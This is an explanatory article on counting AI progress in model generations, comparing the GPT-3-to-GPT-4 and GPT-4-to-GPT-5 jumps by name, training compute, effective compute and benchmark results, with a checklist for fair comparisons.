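# Counting AI progress in generations: how past model jumps are measured and how well they predict the next

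## What a generation of AI models is and why forecasters count in them

In writing about artificial intelligence, a generation is a step in capability between two models, treated as one unit of progress. The best-known steps are those between models in OpenAI's GPT series, the language models that run the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. Forecasters, AI companies and journalists count in such steps when they write that the next model will be as big an advance as the last, or that a single year brought two years' worth of progress.

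When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, New Scientist reported that its gain over GPT-4 was, on many tests, "smaller than the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4". *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete that month, says the reporter named two tests when asked which he meant. On MMLU, a broad knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 solved 67 percent and GPT-5 solved 93.4.

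The figures are correct, but they settle very little. After GPT-4, only 14 points remained to be gained on MMLU, so even a perfect score from GPT-5 would have been a gain only a third as large as the earlier one. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 percent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65 percent. The comparison also depends on the starting model. Most of the people whom GPT-4 astonished in 2023 had previously used GPT-3.5, which was much closer to GPT-4 than GPT-3 was. The two leaps also took different lengths of time. The New Scientist sentence therefore has no clear meaning until someone specifies the models, the scale, what counts as an equal distance on that scale, and whether the claim is about the size of a step or the rate of progress.

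### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer makes it in two stages, starting with pretraining. The developer takes a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or chunks of words. At each point in the text, the program computes a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This stage doesn't target any particular skill. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the resulting model in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a compressor of its data, with latent abilities that the developer must then draw out.

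Post-training, which covers everything the developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text, draws out the model's abilities. The original GPT-3 could barely follow an instruction; further training turned it into InstructGPT in January 2022 and then into the more conversational GPT-3.5. A later method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the good ones. OpenAI uses it to make its "reasoning models", as OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* explains. These models work through a problem at length before answering.

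The balance between pretraining and post-training has shifted. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that until recently, pretraining cost about 100 times as much as post-training for most language models. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to spend far more on post-training and get a good return. In Epoch AI's example, the new techniques let a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match one trained without them on $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. This tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test. Two models of very different size can therefore perform alike, which matters for anyone counting generations.

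A model's size is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Epoch AI counts only the final training run and leaves out the experiments that precede it, which can cost more. Performance is measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, so that different models face the same test. A frontier model is among the most capable at a given date. Size alone does not make a model a frontier model. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes an OpenAI employee calling GPT-4.5 "(probably) the largest model in the world", but the full title of *GPT-4.5*, a review in the newsletter Interconnects, includes the words "Not a frontier model?"

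### From GPT-2 to GPT-6

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Pachocki calls it arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and OpenAI built the first ChatGPT on it in late 2022. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could make productive use of reasoning it wrote out before answering, an ability that later made reasoning models possible. GPT-4.5 followed in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. The reference page *GPT 6* dates the public release of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September 2026, at first to partners only, with pretraining complete around July. GPT-6.2 followed that autumn, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the Astra version the company's "new frontier model".

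Between whole numbers, then, 15 months passed, then 34, then 29, then 13. Whatever one GPT number measures, it isn't time.

The numbering also misses some large advances. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model, which beat the previous best scores on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by double-digit margins. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have called that model GPT-5, and that it would probably have seemed more worthy of the name than the model eventually released as GPT-5.

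### Three definitions of a generation

The simplest way to define a generation is by name. GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation because OpenAI raised the number by one. This definition requires no estimation, but the developer picks the number and has a commercial interest in the choice. The choice can also be unclear. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which relies on reporting by The Information, OpenAI built a model codenamed Orion as its next big step, found the gains too small for the name GPT-5, and released it as GPT-4.5.

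Another explanation is that the name follows a numbering convention. *GPT 4.5*, a page of Glenn Lockwood's personal notes, transcribes a talk in which the team behind the model discussed its training. One speaker described a convention at OpenAI of treating "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Outside estimates give GPT-4.5 about ten times the training compute of GPT-4. Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold increase, so one counts as half a generation, which gives the ".5". Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI may have hoped that a tenfold increase would be enough for a GPT-5. The evidence for either is thin, because the first relies on anonymous sources and the second on a rough transcript that doesn't name the speaker.

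The convention in that talk is a definition by inputs. A generation is a fixed multiple of training compute, usually 100, and Epoch AI agrees that OpenAI historically scaled up by about that much with each whole number. Fractions come from logarithms:

generations = log(increase in compute) ÷ log(100)

The main advantage of defining a generation by its inputs is that forecasters can often estimate them in advance, from budgets and data centres under construction. The weakness is that a hundredfold increase in compute is not a measure of what a model can do.

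Forecasters can also define a generation by results. They pick a reference jump, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, measure it on some yardstick, and count any later gain of the same size as one generation. New Scientist's comparison used this kind of definition. It comes closest to what most people want to know, but the whole difficulty then lies in choosing the yardstick.

GPT-5 is a good test case because the definitions give very different results for it. The table shows the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in generations, where one generation is the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (for compute, the conventional factor of 100).

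| Definition | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| By name | one version number | 1 |
| By inputs: training compute | probably less than 10x | under 0.5 |
| By results: length of tasks | 25x, against 36x before | 0.9 |
| By results: HumanEval | 26 points, against 67 before | 0.4 |
| By results: MMLU | a few points, against 42 before | under 0.35 |

OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so the second row combines outside estimates for GPT-4.5 with Epoch AI's judgement that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. The third row uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task, in skilled-human working time, a model can complete half of the time. Epoch AI calculated the two multiples, and log 25 ÷ log 36 gives 0.9. One could add a row near zero based on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token. In *OpenAI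 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, points out that log-perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's own curve. He attributes almost all of the progress between those models to post-training.

The second row is relevant to someone planning chip purchases, and the third to someone who wants to know what the model could do for a programmer. The third is also the most trustworthy of the results rows, because no ceiling limited high scores. It can also be used to measure the size of a jump separately from the pace of progress. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 the time horizon grew 36-fold in 34 months, doubling about every 6.6 months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 it grew 25-fold in 29 months, doubling about every 6.2 months. The second jump was somewhat smaller, but the pace was, if anything, slightly faster. A smaller jump therefore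 does not imply that "AI progress is slowing down", the conclusion in New Scientist's headline.

### What people use the count for

People often count model generations to make forecasts. If earlier steps were regular in size and timing, a forecaster can extend the series, as Epoch AI did in September 2025 when it predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Pachocki extends the curve of prediction error in the same way and expects "further transformative capabilities" along its next stretch, though he says he does not know what they will be. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that if the recent acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

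Safety policies have begun to depend on the count as well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a policy with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". By Cotra's account, the company meets it when capabilities advance, or look set to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause. The unit is a stretch of past time instead of a named model, but the idea is the same. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and Cotra judged that the company had already crossed its threshold. Outsiders can check this only in part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment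 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's policy has a comparable clause about a "generational model improvement", but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company gives no operational definition of the term.

The public hears the term "generation" used more loosely. Mint's *Future AI to have 'superhuman' capabilities* reports an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the "next generation of models are going to be sobering for everybody". OpenAI headed its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, with the phrase "A new generation of intelligence". Neither phrase is based on a number, but impressions like these spread. According to Obsolete, people in Washington were discussing the consequences of GPT-5's "failure" within weeks of its launch. Two days after that launch, David Sacks, the White House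 adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, and soon afterwards President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell a previously blocked chip to China. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, but beliefs about the pace of AI probably have some influence on such decisions.

### Why measure progress in units of past progress?

Forecasters count in generations because nobody has a better unit. Intelligence has no equivalent of the metre, and Epoch AI concedes that there is "no single, objective measure" of long-term improvement in AI. Benchmarks don't last long enough to supply one. Pachocki remarks that it would make little sense to give GPT-2 or GPT-3 most of today's tests, and models had largely exhausted the tests of that period by the time of GPT-4. Points on a single test aren't equal to each other either, since going from 90 to 95 percent is arguably harder than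 going from 50 to 55.

Describing progress in terms of a past jump avoids some of these problems. Millions of people used GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, so "another step like that one" means something to them that a score on an unfamiliar test would not. A ratio of two jumps also has no units, so a forecaster can compare a result measured in minutes with one measured in percentage points.

The ratio still depends on whether jumps are measured by multiplication or subtraction. METR's estimates put GPT-3's time horizon at nine seconds, GPT-4's at five minutes and GPT-5's at two hours and 17 minutes. By multiplication, as in the table, the second jump is about 0.9 of the first. By subtraction, GPT-4 gained just under five minutes and GPT-5 gained 132, so the second jump counts as 27 generations. Forecasters multiply because the time horizon has doubled at a fairly steady rate for years, and a steady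 trend is easier to extend. That is a good practical reason, but it does not show that equal multiples are equal amounts of intelligence.

To predict how big the next generation will be, a forecaster has to choose the models, choose the scale, measure the past jumps, project the next one, and check the projection against the models that developers release, in that order. Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the later ones. For example, a forecaster who takes GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as the unit, instead of GPT-3 to GPT-4, will find from the same METR estimates that GPT-5 was a step of 1.6 generations.

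## Choosing which models to compare

Anyone who calls GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4 has chosen an earlier model and a later one to compare. Each name covers several versions, so they have also chosen versions, along with a price tier, an amount of reasoning time before each answer, and a set of tools such as web search. If they discuss the pace of progress, they have also chosen a date for each model. People often make these choices without noticing, and some of them change the size of the jump by more than half.

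### Epoch AI's comparison of the two jumps

Around September 2025, Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It used different tests for each jump because newer models were already scoring close to the maximum on GPT-3's tests before GPT-5 came out. To capture "perceived progress", it looked for benchmarks that the AI community cited widely in the years between the two models, especially ones that the earlier model struggled with. It then subtracted the earlier model's percentage score from the later model's.

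GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU and 67 points higher on HumanEval. The tests for the later jump, to GPT-5, included GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. They also included MATH Level 5, which Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes as the 1,324 hardest competition problems in a test set of 5,000. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* reports that the model scored 86 percent on GPQA Diamond and 91 percent on the mock AIME.

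GPT-4's scores depend on the version tested. At the time, the institute had no results on these three tests for the original March 2023 model, so it used the earliest version it could find: the June 2023 update for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo for the mock AIME. It called the resulting gains "a loose lower bound", which assumes that the later versions were at least as good as the original.

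Results for the original model now exist, so we can check. The scores below come from the institute's reference pages *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* and *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)*. The 7 percent figure for GPT-4 Turbo is probably correct.

| Version of GPT-4 | GPQA Diamond | Gain to GPT-5 | Mock AIME | Gain to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 36% | 50 points | 1% | 90 points |
| June 2023 | 31% | 55 points | 1% | 90 points |
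| April 2024 (Turbo) | 47% | 39 points | 7% | 84 points |

The assumption holds on the mock AIME, where using the original model gives a larger gain than using the stand-in, but it fails on GPQA Diamond. There, the June update scored five points below the original, so using it exaggerated the gain. That difference could be due to chance, although the June version also scored slightly lower on MMLU and on a set of school arithmetic problems. Later versions could also differ considerably from each other. Two that OpenAI released less than three months apart, in January and April 2024, scored 40 and 47 percent on MATH Level 5.

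Epoch AI describes its method as naive and the choice of tests as difficult and subjective. The selection rule is also a problem because the later model will nearly always show a large gain on a test that the earlier model did badly on and that people still cite when the later model arrives. If GPT-5 had been weaker, people would probably have been citing somewhat easier tests. The comparison supports the modest conclusion in its title that GPT-5 and GPT-4 were "both major leaps" (Epoch AI, 2025, September newsletter), but it can't show which leap was bigger.

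The later set of tests may also make GPT-5 look better than it is. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that benchmarks tend to use tasks with clear, checkable answers, and that reinforcement learning helps models most on exactly those tasks. OpenAI began to rely on that kind of training in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, so any resulting inflation mostly affects the second jump.

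### Thinking time, price and tools

GPT-5 is a family of models and settings. In ChatGPT, a router sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons at length. Developers can choose one of four levels of reasoning effort. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran eight benchmarks at every level and combined the results into one score in *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025). GPT-5 scored 68 at high effort, 67 at medium, 64 at low and 44 at minimal. The run at high effort used 82 million tokens, about 23 times as many as the 3.5 million used at minimal effort.

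The newsletter Obsolete puts GPT-4 at 25 on what is probably the same index, which makes the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 either 43 points or 19, depending on a setting. The 25 is also uncertain, because the newsletter's author looked for GPT-4's results on the eight tests and found only one, from a later version.

GPT-4 had no effort setting, so no GPT-5 setting matches it exactly, but comparing the two at equal cost is sensible. By Obsolete's figures, a million tokens cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5, about 11 times less. If GPT-4's answers are about as long as GPT-5's at minimal effort, a high-effort GPT-5 answer uses 23 times as many tokens as a GPT-4 answer and costs roughly twice as much. Low or medium effort would probably come closer to GPT-4's cost, and GPT-5 scores nearly as well at those settings as at high effort. By this rough estimate, the fair figure is much closer to 43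 than to 19.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has used the same idea to explain why people disagree about progress. As Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Brundage thinks AI has improved steadily at any given speed, cost and level of public availability. Progress looks faster to people who follow the models that think for longer, and faster still to those who follow the expensive "Pro" versions or the models that companies keep to themselves. A comparison between an older model in a cheap tier and a newer one in an expensive tier therefore includes the effect of spending more as well as the effect of time. Obsolete makes this kind of comparison between GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model that scored 9.3 percent on some difficult mathematics problems, and GPT-5 Pro, which scored nearly 97 percent. The gain would have been large within the standard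 tier too, but some of it comes from the change of tier.

Tools and test software also affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Obsolete reports 65 percent for GPT-5 and Epoch AI reports 74. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, an article from the University of Edinburgh reports 42 percent and Epoch AI reports 25. The second gap is too wide to be due to chance. Most likely, the testers used different versions or allowed different tools.

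Two equal scores can also come from solving different problems. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems from *FrontierMath Tier 4*, once in the ChatGPT web app with search and code, and once through its own testing software. Each run solved six problems, but together they solved eight. A tester would therefore report 13 percent if the model were allowed one attempt, or 17 percent if it were allowed two.

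### Why the same release disappointed people

Most of the critics compared GPT-5 with other recent models rather than with GPT-4. Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take*, called it "still part of the pack, not a giant leap forward" and cited the better result on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, from xAI's Grok 4, released four weeks earlier. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 on several coding tests and barely beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released the same week, on another. Others drew conclusions about the whole field. The computer scientist David Bader said in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), "The improvements are slowing down," and François Fleuret of Meta wrote that a plateau had arrived.

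GPT-4 had faced no such competition. Competitors needed a year to catch up with it, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* similarly reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The index gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. By 2025, almost any new model would therefore have faced a rival only weeks old. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* that progress had felt slow because releases were so frequent and each step was smaller.

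OpenAI had also released intermediate models before GPT-5: GPT-4o in May 2024, o1 later that year, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and o3 in April. The table shows how GPT-5's gain on the index changes when it is compared with more recent models. It combines scores from the model pages with Epoch AI's separate series for o1 and o3, and the gains per year are calculated from the release dates.

| Starting model | Released | Score | Gain to GPT-5 (150) | Gain per year |
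|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 126 | 24 | 18 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 7 | 11 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 3 | 10 |

The jump to GPT-5 is about a tenth as large when measured from o3 as when measured from GPT-4. The gain per year changes much less. GPT-4 Turbo is the exception because OpenAI's models had improved slowly in the year before it and reasoning models arrived soon after. The yearly rate in the last row is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o3 runs from about 145 to 148.5, so even if GPT-5's score were exact, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points.

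### Was GPT-5 a small step?

Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5 the highest score it had ever recorded, but judged that the increase over o3 was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or from GPT-4o to o1. Mowshowitz, who defends GPT-5, thinks everyone can agree on this. Some expert users noticed little change. Wildeford reports that Daniel Litt, a professional mathematician who tests models, found no noticeable improvement in mathematical work.

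The better argument for disappointment with GPT-5 is that people had reason to expect more. When OpenAI showed o3 in December 2024, its results suggested that reinforcement learning might bring very fast gains throughout 2025. Wildeford argues that if that were true, GPT-5 should have been a large jump, and it wasn't. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar view in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He judged that progress in 2025 was probably only somewhat faster than the historical rate, and he lowered his probability of human-level AI before 2029. o3 is the right baseline for this argument, which is about how quickly a new training method was improving models. Neither writer concluded that progress had fallen below its earlier trend.

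The defenders reply that a comparison with GPT-4 has to include what o1 and o3 contributed. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the improvement from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 was bigger than the whole jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is one person's judgement, but most of the gain on the index since GPT-4 did come in that year. The defenders also say that OpenAI wasn't attempting the same kind of step as before, and Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, confirmed in a comment reproduced by Transformer that the model was not another hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* found no step-change over recent models and said that nobody should have expected one.

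This second reply answers Fleuret, who took GPT-5 as evidence that scaling up had stopped working. OpenAI didn't scale up GPT-5, so the model isn't evidence either way. But GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did scale up, had disappointed people six months earlier.

The critics were right about the last step but wrong to infer from it that progress since GPT-4 had been slow. But a forecaster who follows the defenders and includes the gains from o1 and o3 in the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 can't also count o1 to o3 as an extra generation. Similarly, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should include the gains from InstructGPT and GPT-3.5.

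Much of the disagreement would have disappeared if OpenAI had named its models differently. According to both Wildeford and Understanding AI, o1 had the best claim to the name GPT-5. If OpenAI had used that name for the first o1 models in September 2024, the generation from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken 18 months instead of 29, compared with 34 for the previous one. Commentators would probably have written that progress was accelerating, even though the technology was the same.

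### Which date belongs to each model?

Measuring the pace between two models requires a date for each, and each model has several possible dates. OpenAI released the first o1 models in September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. It announced o3 that month and released it on 16 April 2025. The gap between o1 and o3 is three months between first announcements, four months between full releases, and seven months from the release of the first o1 models to the release of o3. The shortest gap gives a pace more than twice as fast as the longest.

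The date also has to match the version that produced the score. Wildeford describes the o3 released to the public in April as underwhelming compared with the December results. A forecaster who dates the April model to December may therefore overstate how quickly OpenAI reached that model's level of performance.

Release dates also make a later generation look quicker than it was if its developer waited less time before releasing it. Obsolete says that OpenAI already had a far more capable model when it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that after GPT-4 companies began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them. If the unreleased model was GPT-4 and OpenAI released GPT-5 promptly, the two models were finished at least 32 months apart but released 29 months apart. Release dates are suitable for studying what the public could use, but the end of training is a better date for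 measuring the pace of research. Companies often don't disclose that date, and outsiders know even less about models that a company never releases.

### A checklist for a fair pair

- Give both jumps the same kind of starting point, either the previous whole generation or the latest model before the release. Otherwise GPT-4 gets the credit for 34 months of work and GPT-5 for four.
- Stay with one developer throughout, or take the best model from any developer at each date. Switching between the two lets a strong release from xAI pass for a slowdown at OpenAI.
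- Decide whether the releases in between belong to the jump, and count them once. Otherwise the same gain from o1 and o3 appears in two generations.
- Name the exact version and use its own scores. The June 2023 stand-in for GPT-4 turned a 50-point gain on GPQA Diamond into one of 55.
- Match the price per answer, or state the difference. A jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Pro includes the benefit of buying a more expensive product.
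- Report the thinking time, and compare each model at a setting that suits the question. Minimal effort hides more than half of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 on Artificial Analysis' index.
- Allow the same tools and the same number of attempts. A second attempt alone took GPT-5 Pro from six solved problems to eight.
- Use the same kind of date at both ends, and the date of the version tested. Mixing o1's full release with o3's announcement would shrink a gap of months to a matter of days.

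## Measuring a generation by training compute

Training compute is the easiest scale for comparing two models. It is a single number with no upper limit, and outsiders can sometimes estimate it from how many chips a company used and for how long. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Compute also rose with each new version number in OpenAI's early GPT models, which led to the convention of counting a hundredfold increase as one generation.

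### The hundredfold rule

The table compares the rule with Epoch AI's estimates, as reported in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay in the Situational Awareness series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The last column counts a hundredfold increase in training compute as one generation.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 4 × 10²¹ | | |
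| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ | 75x | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 27x to 133x | 0.7 to 1.1 |

The rule roughly fits both steps, but two steps are weak evidence of a pattern, and they came about in different ways. Aschenbrenner points out that OpenAI had unused capacity to draw on for GPT-3, going from a small experiment to filling a whole data centre. GPT-4 needed a new and much bigger cluster of chips. OpenAI didn't attempt another increase of the same size for GPT-5, which would have taken it to about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

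Forecasters usually state these increases in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so the number of OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the increase. A hundredfold increase is 2 OOMs, and a threefold increase is about 0.5. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so forecasters can add up gains from different sources when they are stated in OOMs.

### Effective compute

Raw compute misses part of what changes between generations. Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so a later model can match an earlier one with less compute. Effective compute gives the later model credit for this:

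effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

Suppose that developers in 2025 can match a 2023 model with a tenth of its training compute. A 2025 model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP then has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 terms. If efficiency improves g-fold every year, then over t years:

increase in effective compute = increase in training compute × gᵗ

The definition assumes that 2023 methods with ten times the compute would have produced the 2025 model, which hardly anyone tests. It also assumes that the efficiency gain is the same for small and large models.

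### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness contains the best-known forecast of this kind, based on three sources of progress. He expected training compute to keep growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, as it had for a decade and a half, and algorithmic efficiency to grow at about the same rate. The third source, which he called "unhobbling", consists of methods that help a model use abilities it already has, such as training it to follow instructions, letting it reason step by step, or giving it tools.

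| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling (outside the total) | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

He inferred the past algorithmic gains from public clues. For example, GPT-4 cost about as much to use at its launch as GPT-3 had at its own, despite being far better. He estimated that the 2022 Chinchilla finding, about how to balance a model's size against its training data, added at least another 3x.

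His best guess of 5 OOMs is slightly high. His central figures for compute and algorithms add up to 4, and he reaches 5 only with the larger cluster he calls plausible. One OOM a year from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 would also give nearly 5, which may be how he arrived at the figure.

Leaving unhobbling out of the total is a bigger problem, because Aschenbrenner thought it mattered roughly as much as the other two. The count therefore misses gains like the one he cites from METR's set of agentic tasks, where GPT-4's success rate rose from 5 percent for the base model to 20 percent for the version OpenAI released, and to nearly 40 percent with better post-training and tools.

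The forecast also depends on equal numbers of OOMs bringing equal gains in ability. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that a second jump of the same size could produce models able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Scaling laws describe a regular fall in prediction error as compute grows, but not what a model with lower error will be able to do. He accepted that the error bars were large and named a shortage of training data as the most likely reason for progress to stall.

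### How fast do algorithms improve?

Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year for algorithms matches the most widely used estimate, about 3x a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, amount of training data and prediction error on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They fitted an equation in which the error falls as models and datasets grow, and each parameter and token becomes more effective every year. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the two yearly gains combine into one for compute. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of 2.7x a year.

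The second estimate, 6x a year, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They replaced prediction error with a capability score calculated from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

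That figure depends heavily on which Llama models are used to estimate k. It is 4x a year with Llama 2 and 20x with Llama 3.1, because a lower k means compute explains less of the progress and algorithms explain more. The full range is 1x to 50x.

The highest of the three comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For a series of score thresholds on Artificial Analysis' index, the post tracks the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach each one. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by 16x a year at the median threshold and by about 60x a year in a weighted average. Results for individual thresholds ranged from 2x to 30,000x, so the median is the safer figure. The author's overall guess is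 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

In the comments on the full version of the post, a critic objected that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The weighted average fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew that objection. The two disagreed less than it first seemed, since the critic's own forecast for one score implied that the compute needed to reach it would fall about 13-fold in a year.

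### Why the estimates differ

The 3x figure covers only pretraining, while the other two studies include some of the gains from post-training, such as the roughly tenfold saving that came with reasoning models.

The MIRI figure also measures how fast developers catch up to existing models. A developer who wants to match an existing model can train a smaller one on its output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance, but it helps much less with reaching a new one. OpenAI was working at the frontier when it went from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so 16x a year is probably too high for that pair.

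Two features of the MIRI method raise its estimate further. Developers increasingly train their models for the kinds of tests in the index, and the post uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort without counting the compute used to answer. Some of the compute that appears to be saved in training is therefore used later, when the model answers users.

The gain may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers, the type of network behind every GPT model, with older LSTM networks. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000x, and most of it comes from the switch to transformers and from the Chinchilla finding. The largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000x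 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. If it is roughly right, much of the progress that seems to come from a stream of discoveries came from a couple whose benefits grew as developers scaled up.

If gains from algorithms depend on scaling up compute, the two factors in the effective compute formula are not independent. A model like GPT-5, whose developer didn't scale up much, would then gain less from algorithms than the yearly rates imply. However, Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Its article gives a best guess of 10x a year for the overall rate, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x and the caveat that the number might be different on another day.

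### GPT-4 to GPT-5 in effective compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 about 2.4 years after GPT-4. The table shows what each rate would imply over that time if training compute had stayed the same.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over 2.4 years | Generations of 100x | Share of the GPT-3 to GPT-4 jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (2024 estimate) | 14x | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6x (2025 estimate) | 74x | 0.9 | 0.5 |
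| 16x (MIRI's median) | 780x | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The third column is wrong because it divides a gain in effective compute by a hundredfold unit of raw compute. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 also included better algorithms, which contributed about 22x over 2.8 years at 3x a year. Raw compute grew about 60x, using the middle of the range for GPT-4, so effective compute grew about 1,300x, or 3.1 OOMs. The 14x gain for GPT-5 is 1.1 OOMs, a little over a third as many.

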